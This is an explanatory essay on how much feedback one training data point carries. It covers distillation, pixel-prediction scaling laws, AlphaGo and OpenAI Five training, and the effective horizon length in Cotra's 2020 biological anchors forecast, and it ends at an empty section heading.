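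The teacher in the speech experiment had learned from all 700 million examples, so the result doesn't show that 20 million are enough to learn the task from scratch. An estimate of the total data or compute has to include the teacher. Distillation also helped when the student had the full set. The researchers trained ten networks on it separately and averaged their predictions, which gave an accuracy of 61.1%. A single network that learned from these averages reached 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for the same network trained on labels. Both used the same recordings, so this improvement came from better targets.

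A smaller test used pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training set, so it could learn about threes only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. After they corrected the student's general reluctance to answer "3", it recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set. They chose the size of the correction using the test set itself, which makes the figure somewhat flattering. (Developers now also distil language models on the students' own attempts at a task.)

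### A picture as 3,072 targets

A model can also get more feedback from a picture by predicting the picture itself. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this at OpenAI with about 100 million pictures from the web. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and wrote it out row by row as a sequence of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 tokens. A Transformer then predicted each value from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words, so each picture gave it 3,072 targets instead of the one a classifier would get.

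The researchers estimated that even an ideal model would have a loss of 6,806 nats, or about 9,800 bits, on an average picture of this size. That is almost a thousand times the information in an ImageNet label. Most of it has little to do with what the picture shows. Exact shades and textures are partly random, and a model can predict them well without recognizing the object pictured, such as a dog.

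Neighbouring pixels also share some of the same information. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 16 times as many colour values as one of 8 by 8, but the estimated total loss of an ideal model is only about 11 times as high. The average loss per value falls from 3.1 to 2.2 nats, so each target in the larger picture gives the model less information on average.

Henighan and colleagues also trained models on pictures with captions, to measure how much information the two share. With their best models they measured about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, and concluded that a 32 by 32 picture is worth only two or three words. By that estimate, a caption gives about as much information about a tiny picture as an ImageNet label can. The estimate is rough, and was twice as high before the researchers gave the models extra training on pictures alone and captions alone. It also includes only the information those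 models could extract, and better models would probably extract more.

Learning to predict colour values still helps with recognition. The researchers took the models trained on web pictures, replaced the last layer with a classifier and trained them further on ImageNet labels. The earlier training made almost no difference for small models, but large models learned faster and became much more accurate than the same models trained on labels alone. Accuracy kept improving with size even among models whose loss on colour values was already close to the estimated minimum. So the last small improvements in predicting pixels seem to teach a model much of what it needs to classify images, and the total number of bits gives little idea of their value.

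### Twenty times as much training as language

In a section on forecasting compute, Hilton and colleagues write that 32 by 32 pictures required about 20 times as much training as language in this work. This compares models of the same size, each trained with the amount of compute for which that size is best.

The factor isn't quite constant. It is about 16 for a billion parameters and 24 for ten billion, according to the fitted formulas in Henighan and colleagues, who took the one for language from Kaplan and colleagues. For a billion parameters, the formulas imply about 10 billion tokens of text or 160 billion colour values, which make only 53 million pictures. The choice of data point doesn't change the compute, but the image model needs 16 times as many data points as the language model if each colour value counts as one, and about 1/190 as many if each picture does.

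These fits have the same learning-rate problem as Kaplan and colleagues' study. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the work at Google DeepMind by varying the model size within fixed compute budgets, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for text. At 32 by 32 pixels, the best ratio was over 400 tokens per parameter, 10 to 20 times the ratio for text. They attribute the difference to how little a single pixel means compared with a word like "cat", which implies fur and whiskers, since a grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

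The old and new factors look similar, but they are based on different tokens. Yan and colleagues treated each pixel as one token, so a 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 tokens, rather than the 3,072 it has when each colour value is a token. Ten to twenty pixels contain 30 to 60 colour values, so the newer estimate of pictures per token of text is one and a half to three times as high as the older one.

Yan and colleagues also compared image resolutions. The table gives their projections for the best ImageNet accuracy from a training budget of 10²² FLOP. The pixel column is the number of pictures multiplied by the number of pixels in each.

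| Picture size | Parameters | Pictures | Pixels | Projected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.78 billion | 2.33 billion | 0.60 trillion | 43.1% |
| 32 × 32 | 3.39 billion | 0.58 billion | 0.59 trillion | 60.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 3.88 billion | 0.1 billion | 0.4 trillion | 62.7% |

From the first row to the last, the data requirement falls by a factor of about 23 if counted in pictures but by only about a third if counted in pixels. The pixel is therefore the more stable unit across resolutions, at least for predicting pixels, as one would expect if the model learns from every pixel.

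The best amount of data also depends on the model's task. With the same budget at 32 by 32 pixels, the best model for completing the missing half of a picture had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 1.47 billion pictures. It was a third of the size of the best model for classification and used two and a half times as many pictures. Completing a picture requires fine textures and rare details that a classifier can ignore.

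Even with more targets, learning still takes a lot of compute. Yan and colleagues project that predicting pixels would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet. MAE and DINO, two established methods that learn from unlabelled pictures in other ways, reach comparable accuracy with 4.6 × 10²⁰ and 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of that. The projection is uncertain. The researchers' formula predicted 46.39% accuracy for a test run of 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the model reached 46.41%, but 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly 3,000 times as much compute. They expect pixel prediction to become feasible within five years if the compute for leading models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, and they consider compute a tighter limit than the supply of pictures.

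### Choosing how many tokens a picture becomes

Most models that handle both text and pictures avoid this problem by using fewer, larger tokens. Henighan and colleagues already tried this, using a separate network to compress a 64 by 64 picture into a grid of codes that served as tokens. One version produced 256 codes and another 1,024, whereas the raw picture has 12,288 colour values. The designer of the compression network decides how many targets a picture provides.

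Designers can also decide how much each target counts. Henighan and colleagues, in their models for pictures with captions, gave the average loss on the picture nine times the weight of the average loss on the text. But each example had 3,072 colour values and only 128 text tokens, so one text token still counted 2.7 times as much as one colour value.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, studied models that learn from text and pictures together from the start. They divided each picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turned each square into one token. Each token stands for 588 colour values.

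The picture tokens are only inputs. The models generate only text, so all the targets are in the text. But the researchers count every picture and text token as training data and use the total in the usual compute rule. A picture with a 20-token caption therefore adds 276 tokens to the dataset and the compute calculation but only about 20 targets, which is still more than the single label a classifier would get. In the standard mixture, picture tokens outnumbered text tokens by 1.19 to 1, so more than half of the "training tokens" had no target of their own.

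Despite this, the results resembled those for text. From 457 training runs, Shukor and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.4 times as large, trained on about three times as many tokens. When picture tokens made up more of the mixture, the best plan shifted from larger models towards longer training. This shift may be noise, because the exponent for model size differed by about 0.05 between the mixtures with the most and the fewest picture tokens, and its standard deviation across resamples of the runs was about 0.09.

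At a higher resolution of 448 by 448 pixels, a picture divided into squares of the same size would become 1,024 tokens, about as many as these models could process at once. The extra 768 tokens might help the model read small print or recognize a distant object. They would nearly quadruple the compute for the captioned picture, but the caption would still provide 20 targets.

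## Playing Go and Dota 2: a move, a position or a whole game

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, so a program that learns from it gets about 150 positions but only one result. DeepMind encountered this difference while building AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap.

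### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo chose its moves partly by using a value network, which took a position and predicted the game's result as a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training reduced the squared difference between the prediction and the actual result. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained this network on human games from KGS, an online Go server. The dataset had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, or about 184 per game, and every position in a game had that game's result as its target.

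The network memorized the results instead of learning to judge new positions. Neighbouring positions differ by only one stone, so an unusual arrangement in one corner may stay on the board for a hundred moves. A network that recognizes the arrangement can predict that game's winner from memory, which lowers its error on all hundred positions but doesn't help with any other game. The results also contain at most one bit of information per game. The network's layer sizes imply about 4 million parameters, or 25 per bit. Krizhevsky and colleagues had attributed overfitting on ImageNet to a ratio of only five parameters per bit.

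The researchers then had AlphaGo play over 30 million games against itself and kept a single position from each. In each game, a network trained to imitate human players chose the moves up to a random point. The program then made one random legal move, for variety, and saved the resulting position. A stronger network played the rest of the game to determine the result.

| Training data | Positions | Results | Error on training positions | Error on test positions |
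|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, all positions | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position per game | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The two collections have almost the same number of data points if each position counts as one, but the second has nearly 190 times as many if each result counts as one. The gap between training error and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is less informative, because the first test used human games and the second used self-play games, which may not be equally easy to predict.

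Producing independent positions took a lot of computation. If a self-play game is about as long as a human one, playing 30 million of them takes about 5.5 billion forward passes through a network. The value network trained on 50 million batches of 32 positions, or 1.6 billion positions. Counting the backward pass, this training was equivalent to about 4.8 billion forward passes. Producing the data therefore took about as much computation as training on it, but the usual rule for training compute covers only the training.

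The same 160,000 human games that were far too little data for predicting winners were enough to train AlphaGo's policy network, which took a position and gave a probability for each possible move. Silver and colleagues trained it on the same KGS positions to predict the move that the human player had chosen. The version used in matches was right on 58.0% of the training positions and 55.4% of the test positions, so it overfitted only slightly. Its design was nearly the same as the value network's, but every position had its own target.

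Sharing one result among many moves doesn't always lead to memorization either. The researchers improved the policy network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game and nothing before. The network played 10,000 batches of 128 games, 1.28 million in total, in one day on 50 graphics processors. It then won more than 80% of its games against the version it had started from. Each batch consisted of new games, so the network had no fixed set of results to memorize. The shared result still made the feedback noisy, so on a second attempt the researchers subtracted the value network's prediction from each result, which made a win from a winning position count for little. This reduced the noise and made the network slightly stronger.

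### AlphaGo Zero's target for every move

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself, but it got much more feedback from each game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which outputs both a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and passing) and a prediction of the winner.

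Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rates as probable or that have turned out well in earlier simulations. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the averages for all the moves that led there. Later simulations use the updated averages, so they visit good moves more often. After 1,600 simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability. If the search visited three moves 960, 480 and 160 times, their probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

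These probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network does without search, so they can serve as targets for it. For each position, training minimizes

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + a penalty on large parameters

where z is the result of the game, v the predicted result, πₐ the search probability of move a, and pₐ the network's probability for that move. The first term is the value network's error from 2016. The second is the cross-entropy of a language model, except that the target can be divided among several moves. This resembles distillation, with the network and its search together acting as the teacher. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better targets.

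A game of 200 moves therefore yields 200 targets for moves and one result that all the positions share. Naming one of 362 moves takes up to 8.5 bits, so the targets for moves could carry as much as 1,700 bits, while the result carries at most one. As with pixels, the number of bits is a poor measure of their value, and the result matters because it keeps the search's evaluations tied to who wins. Most of the targets for moves may also be ordinary labels that each name a single move, because the program always played the most visited move after the first 30 moves of a game, and the paper's formula, read literally, then gives that move a probability of 1.

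AlphaGo Zero's main training run took three days and 4.9 million games, only about a sixth as many as were used to produce the data for the 2016 value network. In that run it learned both to choose moves and to predict winners. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A longer run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games.

But each of these games took far more computation to play than to train on. At 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games contain about a billion positions, and each needed up to 1,600 evaluations by the network. Training processed 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Including the backward pass, that is equivalent to about 4.3 billion forward passes, compared with about 1.6 trillion for the search. A forecaster who applied the training rule to AlphaGo Zero's positions would miss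 more than 99% of the computation.

AlphaGo Zero also didn't need to throw away all but one position per game. It drew each batch at random from all the positions in the latest 500,000 games, so only about four pairs of positions in a typical batch came from the same game. Each game's result still came up repeatedly in different batches, but new games kept replacing the old ones.

Silver and colleagues showed separately that a change of method could prevent memorization even on the old human games. They trained a network of the new design on the KGS collection, with the human player's move and the result as targets, and gave the error on the result a hundredth of its usual weight. The network's error in predicting winners was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games, where the 2016 network had 0.19 and 0.37. Going by its layer sizes, the new network had over five times as many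 parameters as the old one, so someone counting bits per parameter would have expected it to memorize more. Most of its training came from predicting moves, which probably taught it features that also help to judge positions. But the experiment changed the design, the size and the weighting together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

On the error scale in the AlphaGo Zero paper, a network that rates every position as even would get 0.25. If the 2016 figures are on this scale, as their place in the same table suggests, the first value network, which had memorized 160,000 game results, did worse than that on new games.

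### A match of 20,000 timesteps

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's main building. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two matches to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a match lasts about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the program acts on every fourth frame, so a match has about 20,000 timesteps, more than a hundred times the number of moves in a game of Go.

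At the peak of training, each parameter update averaged the gradients from 2,949,120 timesteps of play. There are several other ways to count that batch.

| Unit | Number in one batch |
|---|---|
| One hero's view of one timestep | 14.7 million |
| Timestep | 2.9 million |
| Sample of 16 timesteps, which the program processes as one sequence | 184,320 |
| Segment of 256 timesteps, which the game machines send to training | 11,520 |
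| Match of 20,000 timesteps | 147 |

The last two rows only convert the amount of play. The batch was a random mixture of samples from many matches, most of them still in progress.

Waiting for matches to finish would have been impractical. The machines ran the game at about half speed, so a match could take two hours. One update per finished match would have allowed only about 2,000 updates in the 180 days of training, whereas OpenAI Five made about seven million. Early in the project, the researchers collected whole matches and kept training on older data while they waited. By the time a match arrived, the network had changed thousands of times, so the gradients from the old play were often useless or even harmful. The final system sent data every 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play.

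Of the 78 segments in a typical match, only the last contains the result. In the others, a prediction takes its place. Besides choosing actions, the network predicts the total reward still to come, and at the end of a segment the training program uses this prediction in place of the rest of the match. It then measures how much better or worse each timestep turned out than the network had expected:

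surprise = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The factor γ is just below 1, so we can ignore it for now. If the network predicted 2.0 points, then received 0.1 and now predicts another 2.5, the surprise is about 0.6 points, and training makes the actions just before it more likely. Each action gets credit for the surprises that follow it, with each timestep counting about 5% less than the one before. Most of the credit therefore comes from the next 20 timesteps, or less than three seconds. Later consequences affect an action's credit only through the network's predictions.

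This method turns a match into thousands of pieces of feedback, but their quality depends on predictions that the network also has to learn. The network seems to learn them early. Berner and colleagues also trained a small extra output to predict the chance of winning. In a second full training run, called Rerun, version 5,000 of about 56,000 still played badly but could already predict to some extent which situations lead to a win.

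Rerun also shows how far the counts can diverge over a whole training run. Each version took 32 batches of 983,040 timesteps, and all the versions together took about 1.8 trillion timesteps, equivalent to 88 million full-length matches. The network had 159 million parameters, so there were about 11,000 data points per parameter if a data point is a timestep, and about half a data point per parameter if it is a match.

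The compute rule should count each hero's view at each timestep, rather than either of these units, because a copy of the network runs for each of the five heroes. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of views gives 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about two-thirds of the 1.3 × 10²² that the researchers report for the training passes. The rest probably comes from parts of the network that use the same parameters many times per timestep, once for each character or object in view. Training passes accounted for only about 30% of the cost of the machines. Choosing actions during play and running the game each cost about as much.

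### Rewards before the end of the match

Berner and colleagues also added shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for events that usually help towards the real goal. These make credit assignment easier because they arrive sooner. The researchers chose them at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and hardly changed them afterwards. A hero gets 0.006 points for each unit of gold and loses a point for dying. Winning brings 5 points to every member of the team, but destroying one of the enemy's barracks brings 6.

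Players grow much stronger during a match, so without a correction most of the reward would come from the last minutes. The program multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a barracks is worth only 1.3 points. The program also subtracts the average reward of the opposing team, so that one side can gain only what the other loses.

With five heroes, training must also identify which hero's actions led to a reward. A reward shared by the whole team is noisy feedback for a hero who did nothing to earn it. Early in training, each hero's reward was 70% its own and 30% the team's average. By the end, the heroes shared all rewards equally, since a hero should sometimes sacrifice itself for the others. The researchers found that sharing less at first reduced the variation in the gradients.

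In a small experiment, OpenAI removed the shaped rewards and trained the program only on whether it won or lost. They expected little, but the program learned to beat a hand-written one consistently. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and over 250 for OpenAI Five at the end of training. A difference of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of matches. The program needed far more play than the same program with shaped rewards, and it played the opening of a match less well than the later fights. So one result per match was enough for learning to begin, at least with the help of the network's own predictions. Forecasters can't use the experiment to work out how much data the shaped rewards saved over a full training run, because it covered only early training and also changed how far ahead the program looked for rewards.

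### From discount rate to horizon

How far ahead it looks depends on the discount rate, γ in the formula above, which many papers call the discount factor. A reward that arrives k timesteps after an action counts towards that action at γᵏ times its full value. If γ were 0.9, a reward of 1 point would count as 0.9 after one timestep, 0.81 after two and 0.35 after ten.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1 / (1 − γ), which gives a natural measure of how many timesteps matter. To express it in game time, Berner and colleagues multiply by the length of a timestep, T, which is 0.133 seconds:

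horizon = T / (1 − γ)

In most of the researchers' experiments, γ was 0.9993, so the formula gives a horizon of 0.133 / 0.0007 = 190 seconds. They report 180 seconds, or 1,350 timesteps, because γ was 0.99926 before rounding. The weight given to a reward falls gradually with its delay, to 37% at one horizon and 14% at two.

The table lists the settings the researchers used and how much a reward 45 minutes later counts toward an action in the first second under each setting.

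| Horizon | Discount rate | Weight after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | practically zero |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 4% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 47% |

With a horizon of 180 seconds, winning a 45-minute match has almost no influence on how the program learns to play the opening. It has to learn the opening from shaped rewards that arrive within the next few minutes, which is why the researchers set the horizon to an hour when they removed those rewards.

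To test whether a longer horizon helps, they took a skilled version trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins against the original version, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though each increase helped less than the last. They concluded that the algorithm could assign credit correctly over many minutes. They started with a skilled network because they expected only skilled players to plan far ahead, so a beginner might have gained nothing. The experiment also gives little evidence about how much more data a longer horizon requires. Hilton and colleagues later studied that question in a toy task with handwritten digits, and used a simpler one-on-one version of Dota 2 only to study the effect of model size.

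The main run raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 over the ten months. Rerun raised it only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet won over 98% of its matches against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had other advantages because it trained on the final version of the game from the start, but play at that level evidently did not require the last increase to 840 seconds.

### Using the same play twice

A language model can train on the same text four times with little loss compared with fresh text, but Berner and colleagues found that using each sample from OpenAI Five's games two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With eight uses, the program sometimes failed to learn to play competently.

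The researchers measured speed by the number of versions a run needed to reach a given skill. Each version trains on the same number of timesteps, so a run that uses every sample twice needs half as much new play per version. If it also needs twice as many versions, it needs as much new play as a run that uses each sample once, and twice the training compute. In that case, the second use of the data is worth practically nothing. A run that used each sample three times and also needed twice as many versions would save a third of the new play.

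Data that was about eight versions old slowed learning significantly, even when the program used it only once. That is a delay of a few minutes in a project of many months. A move is most informative about the version of the program that made it, and after a few updates the program plays slightly differently. Text doesn't go out of date in this way, because the next word in a book is the same however good the model has become.

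The amount of data also depended on batch size. Batches eight times larger reached a given skill in about 2.5 times fewer versions, so they used about 3.2 times as much play. These experiments covered roughly the first week of training, with smaller batches than the main run, and the researchers didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size. They suspected that larger batches would help more later in training, when improving gets harder. Still, using larger batches to get a result sooner can mean that the same program needs three times as many timesteps to reach the same skill.

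### Two minutes or fourteen

Cotra's 2020 forecast gives OpenAI Five's horizon as about 2 minutes and the length of a match as about 20. Neither figure agrees well with the paper by Berner and colleagues. The horizon rose from 1 minute to 14 during the main run. The paper does give a two-minute horizon, but for a side output that predicted which buildings would fall and did not influence play. Berner and colleagues put the usual match length at 45 minutes. The 24 matches they list against strong human teams averaged 31 minutes, including nine that ended in surrender. The two against OG took 38 and 21 minutes.

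The ratio between the two figures is more accurate. In Cotra's numbers, a match is ten times as long as the horizon. For a 45-minute match, the ratio fell from 45 to about 3 over the main run, and from 15 to 7.5 in Rerun. Ten is therefore a fair middle value, and Cotra is right more broadly that a program can learn a long game with a much shorter horizon.

The range shows that the game alone doesn't determine the size of a data point. Dota 2 matches were about as long in April 2019 as when training began, but by then the researchers had made the horizon 14 times longer, and they could have chosen other values. Researchers also chose the shaped rewards, AlphaGo Zero's search, and the use of a single position per game to train AlphaGo's value network. A game's rules determine when the result arrives, but the training method also affects how much feedback a program gets before then and how many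 games it needs. A forecaster who knows only how long a task takes therefore doesn't yet know the size of a data point.

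## The 2020 biological anchors forecast: from one second to many years per data point

For a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra had to estimate the size of the data points in a task on which nobody had yet trained a model. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined a "transformative" model as one whose copies would make the economy grow about ten times faster. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considered data points lasting from one second to 32 years. If nothing else in the forecast changes, training with 32-year data points takes a billion times as much computation as training with one-second ones. Cotra released the report as a draft and warned in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its estimates were "very much in flux".

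### The formula term by term

The main part of the forecast estimates training compute as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. Training a model of that size takes K × P^α data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point. Multiplying H by the number of data points gives the total experience needed for training, and multiplying that by F gives the training computation in FLOP.

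Subjective seconds make models comparable with people, however fast the computer is. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the forecast, quotes an example from Cotra. People read three or four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person needs a thousand times as many FLOP per real second as it would at human speed, but the same number per subjective second.

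Cotra converts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens into about 3,000 years of reading, or just over three tokens a second, day and night. Someone reading three or four words a second, with every three words making about four tokens, would need 1,800 to 2,400 years. The difference is negligible in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude.

The estimate of F starts from the brain, which has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP, the brain performs around 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts, giving cameras and eyes as an example. But a transformative model wouldn't need all of a brain's abilities, which might save one order of magnitude. The central estimate of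 F is therefore 10^16, ten times the figure for the brain.

Cotra derives the number of parameters, P, from F. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra assumes that a model working at human speed needs 0.1 to 10 passes a second, because people speak and read a few words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's central value for P is 3 × 10^14, slightly less than the number of synapses in a human brain.

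K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the model. Cotra estimated both from existing models and from theory. The central value of α is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. In a worked example, Cotra sets K to 1,700, so the transformative model, with 3 × 10^14 parameters, needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, roughly two per parameter.

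Multiplying by F leaves a short version of the formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 × H

(The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, which would roughly triple the cost. That is a small correction compared with the uncertainty about H.)

### What the effective horizon length measures

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the average amount of data it takes to tell, with a given confidence, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance" (quoted in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project). A perturbation is a small change to the model's parameters. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, Epoch AI suggests that the horizon might be the length of the sentence.

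The definition covers several reasons why a task might need more data. The true measure of success may arrive rarely, and a substitute for it may be noisy or biased. An action's consequences may take a long time to unfold or depend on chance. Some important situations may be very rare. Cotra expects reinforcement learning to have longer horizons than learning from labels or predicting text, and expects horizons to vary widely within each kind of training.

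Some readers have complained that the units shift. The definition describes an amount of data, Cotra measures it in seconds, and the formula requires H to be in seconds per data point. Converting data into subjective seconds is harmless if everyone agrees how much a person takes in per second. The step to seconds per data point is harder to justify, because one data point is rarely enough to tell whether a change helps. Judging by their ideal batch size, Kaplan and colleagues' largest models needed one to two million tokens for that, or four to seven days of reading at Cotra's speed. Taken literally, the definition would then give next-word prediction a horizon of several days, but Cotra puts the shortest tasks at about one second. H is easier to understand as how much more experience a task needs than next-word prediction does to get feedback of the same quality.

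Filan asked how the horizon differed from gradient noise, and Cotra answered with two examples. An image classifier that gets feedback on only one picture in ten needs more pictures, but it can process them all in parallel because no guess depends on an earlier one. A robot making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait and pour, in sequence, before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, even if that feedback is perfectly reliable.

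Filan objected that the total computation may be the same in both cases. Cotra agreed that researchers call both problems noise, but gave a practical reason to separate them. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as those used to fit the scaling law, but not that they would be as short. In 2015, programs learned Atari games with discount rates that focused training on rewards in the next seven seconds. By 2020, the equivalent for Dota 2 and StarCraft was five to ten minutes. H corrects for this trend. But rare labels would also lengthen the image classifier's horizon under the report's definition, so Cotra's later explanation is narrower than that definition.

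### Three ranges of horizon length

In the same interview, Cotra said that low and high estimates of training compute differ mainly over "what counts as a data point". Besides single words and whole games, her examples included an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. At the extreme, a data point could be an animal's whole life, and the feedback would be whether it reproduced.

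Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, with the horizons in each a thousand times as long as those in the one before. Within a range, every tenfold step is equally likely, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. In the table, the fourth column applies the short version of the formula to the median horizon, and the last column gives the medians that Cotra reports.

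| Range | Length of a data point | Median | FLOP from single values | Cotra's median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

(The report prints the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which must be a slip. Only a lower end of a million seconds, or 12 days, fits the median of one year.)

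The reported medians are heavily rounded. The ranges are exactly a thousand times apart, so the medians should be too, but Cotra's are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI lists them as 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, which are about 300 times apart. Unrounded medians near 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would explain both sets.

Multiplying single values still gives a result about seven times too high. Cotra instead gave each input a probability distribution, drew values at random, multiplied them and took the median of the results. This median equals the product of the separate medians only under special conditions, for example if the inputs vary independently and their distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. But a model with a high F also has a high P here, because Cotra derived one from the other. K and α are probably linked too, because any curve fitted to existing models has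 to pass near the same points. A small difference in α is enough to produce the gap, since lowering it from 0.8 to 0.74 divides the number of data points by seven.

A thousandfold difference in cost has a smaller effect on the date than one might expect. According to Epoch AI, the forecast has the price of computation halving every 2.5 years and the efficiency of algorithms doubling every two to three. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these trends make ten doublings, a factor of about a thousand, in roughly eight years, or twelve once spending has reached its limit. (They have since turned out too slow, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports.)

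Cotra gave the three ranges a combined probability of 65%, including 30% for the medium one. The report calls the horizon its biggest source of uncertainty. In the interview, Cotra ranked it second, after the brain's computing power, which affects all six estimation methods.

### The case for data points lasting years

The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn with current training methods. Professional players of StarCraft or Dota 2 practise for a few years. By Cotra's count, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI Five needed 7,000. GPT-3 was trained on 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

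Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, because it would either take over many different jobs or do the hardest parts of research. Researchers had used gradient descent, the standard training method, for decades without making it much more efficient, so Cotra thought they were unlikely to write an algorithm by hand that learns as well as a human. The alternative is meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

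Evolution probably produced human learning in this way. Training a guide dog takes months, and animals learn circus tricks over weeks or months. Evolution could test whether one brain learned better than another only over an animal's life, and the average generation in the relevant part of our ancestry lasted months or years. Finding out which of two similar models learns better might therefore take about as long. Cotra calls this a naive default and doesn't claim that training has to repeat all the work of evolution. A separate estimate of about 10^41 FLOP covers that possibility.

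Such training might place many copies of a model in a rich simulated world, where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years per episode. A model could also spend subjective years working on a proof or a novel before a human judges the result. Either way, the model would have to run far faster than a person. Cotra imagines a few subjective years passing in a few hours of real time.

Filan asked whether training would take decades even if somebody could pay for it. Cotra replied that training can often process a hundred million data points in a thousand steps, with the 100,000 in each step run in parallel. If a year-long data point took an hour of real time, a thousand steps would take about six weeks. Cotra thought this kind of solution was reasonably likely to work for short and medium horizons, but was unsure about the longest ones.

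### A model that learns new video games

Cotra tested the argument on a smaller problem, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need several hours to learn to play a new game well, and Cotra set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, because mice can learn complex behaviour but it is less clear whether much smaller animals can.

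The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10. At one hour each, they add up to over seven million years of play. The compute is

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost about $200 million. The formula printed in the report uses 10^11 for the number of parameters, which would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but the stated result follows from 3 billion parameters. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent so much on a model of little commercial value.

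If a data point were a single token, the same model would cost about $20,000 to train. The example would explain why models in 2020 could write fluently but had not learned how to learn a game. But this assumes that a data point for learning a game is an hour long, and the models might have failed at the games for some other reason.

### The case for data points lasting seconds or minutes

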